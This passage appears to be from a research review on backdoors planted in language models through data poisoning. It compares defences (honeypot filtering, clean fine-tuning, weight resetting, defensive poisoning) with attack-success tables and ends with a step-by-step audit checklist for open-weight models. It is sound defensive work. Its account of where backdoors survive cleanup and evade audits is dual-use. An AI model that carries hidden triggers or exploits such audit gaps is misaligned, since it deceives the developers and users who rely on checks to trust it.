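Suppose the main model's average loss is 0.5. Dividing the honeypot's loss on each example by this average gives a ratio of 0.02 for a poisoned example with a loss of 0.01, and 1.2 for a normal example with a loss of 0.6. The main model's training skips examples whose ratio is below a threshold, and the developer discards the honeypot afterward. For triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, this method reduced attack success to about 20%, compared with 60% for the best earlier defence. The method assumes that the trigger is easier to learn than the task, so it could exclude useful examples if the task has easy cues of its own.

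Removing a backdoor from a finished model is harder. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model on a small clean dataset, the attack's success rate stayed at almost exactly 100%.

Fine-tuning on more clean data helps remove a backdoor, but tests can overstate how much. Raghuram and colleagues fine-tuned their "tell me seriously" model on 20,000 clean restaurant and business reviews from Yelp. On three other sets of reviews, the trigger's success rate fell from 73–85% to 13% or less. On the film reviews used to plant the backdoor, it fell only from 99% to 86%, and it was still 53% after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean reviews. An auditor who tested the cleaned model only on the other three sets would wrongly conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone.

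Resetting suspicious rows is more direct. Zhang and colleagues restored the 200 rows with the highest scores to their values in the base model. They also replaced a random share of the other weights with the base model's and fine-tuned the mixture on clean data. This reduced average attack success from 100% to between 12% and 18% on three sentiment tasks and lowered accuracy by about two points. In the worst case, the backdoor still worked 66% of the time.

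Jiang and colleagues overwrite only the most-changed numbers in a suspicious row, using values from the row of the padding token, which carries no meaning. The success rate of attacks that insert words or sentences fell below 10% on all three of their main datasets.

Resetting weights removes a backdoor only if those weights hold it. Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their base values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The scan had found a trace of the trigger, but the other weights were enough to produce the behaviour.

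*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes a different approach, in which the developer adds harmless backdoors to the training data. Four strings, such as "mn" and "bb", each trigger a fixed series of random words. The method relies on the model representing these known triggers and the attacker's unknown trigger similarly. The developer then trains the model to answer normally when the known triggers are present, hoping that this also disables the unknown one.

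They tested this on chat models after poisoning 20% of the training data to produce rude answers. The table shows how often the trigger worked in Llama-2-7B:

| Defence | The token "cf" | A fixed sentence | A sentence structure | GPT-4o's writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 96.3% | 96.3% | 83.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 80.3% | 91.3% | 94.5% | 1.8% |
| Removing improbable words | 29.4% | 80.6% | 86.6% | 53.7% |
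| Mixing with a clean model | 10.1% | 41.3% | 80.3% | 0.5% |
| Defensive poisoning | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The known triggers closely resemble "cf", which could have made that case easy, but the method also worked on triggers that contain no fixed words. It lowered accuracy on ordinary instructions from 85% to 81% in the "cf" experiment with Qwen3-8B, a newer model. A more important limitation is that the developer has to add the harmless backdoors while training on the poisoned data, so the method is of little use to someone who receives a finished model.

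### Would repairing a glitch token remove a backdoor?

Nobody appears to have tested this. The studies of glitch-token repairs didn't try them on backdoored models.

Whether repairing a token removes a backdoor probably depends on the repair and on where the backdoor is stored. GlitchEdit replaces much of a token's row with the rows of its neighbours, so it should weaken content stored in that row. If the content is in other weights, the new row might no longer activate it, but something else could. Africa and Holmes found this in two of their three models after removing a token's rows.

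GlitchPatch uses a replacement table to send the model different tokens for the same text, so a single-token trigger might stop working when someone types it. The backdoor would remain in the weights, and anyone who ran the model without the table could still use it.

These repairs also apply only to tokens that fail simple tasks, so they would miss a trigger that the model can repeat and spell, or one that is a phrase made of ordinary tokens. An experiment could plant the same behaviour on an under-trained token by training only the token's row, only an adapter, or the whole model, and then try each repair on all three versions.

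### A checklist for an open-weight model

Someone who receives an open-weight model can run these checks in order, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the files' checksums with those the developer published. As Kurita and colleagues point out, a match proves only that the files are the developer's, so it is worth no more than the developer's own trustworthiness.
2. Download the base model from its original source and compare the two tokenizers. Look for new vocabulary entries, especially ordinary phrases that have become single tokens.
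3. Compare the weights. If the embedding rows differ, rank them by how far they moved relative to each word's frequency. If they are identical, the fine-tuning is in the other weights, and the row comparison can't rule out a backdoor.
4. List the under-trained tokens in both models. Add any token that is on the base model's list but not the suspect's to the candidates.
5. If the fine-tuning data is available, look for words and short phrases that occur almost only with one kind of answer.
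6. Run the suspect on an isolated computer and insert every vocabulary entry into about 100 prompts typical of the intended use. Do the same with the base model or a clean fine-tune, and keep the tokens that affect only the suspect.
7. Search for longer triggers with a method that reconstructs memorized examples and, if clean fine-tunes are available, with one that reads the weights. Test each result, along with close variants, on both models.
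8. If a trigger works, discard the model and fine-tune the trusted base model on data that has passed the same checks. If that is impossible, mix in the base model's weights, fine-tune on clean data, and test the trigger again on the kind of text where it worked best.
9. Repair glitch tokens only after the audit, because the repairs change the rows and inputs that the audit examines. Then repeat the single-token scan.
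10. Limit what the model can do without approval, even if every check finds nothing. Khilar cites proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient audit.
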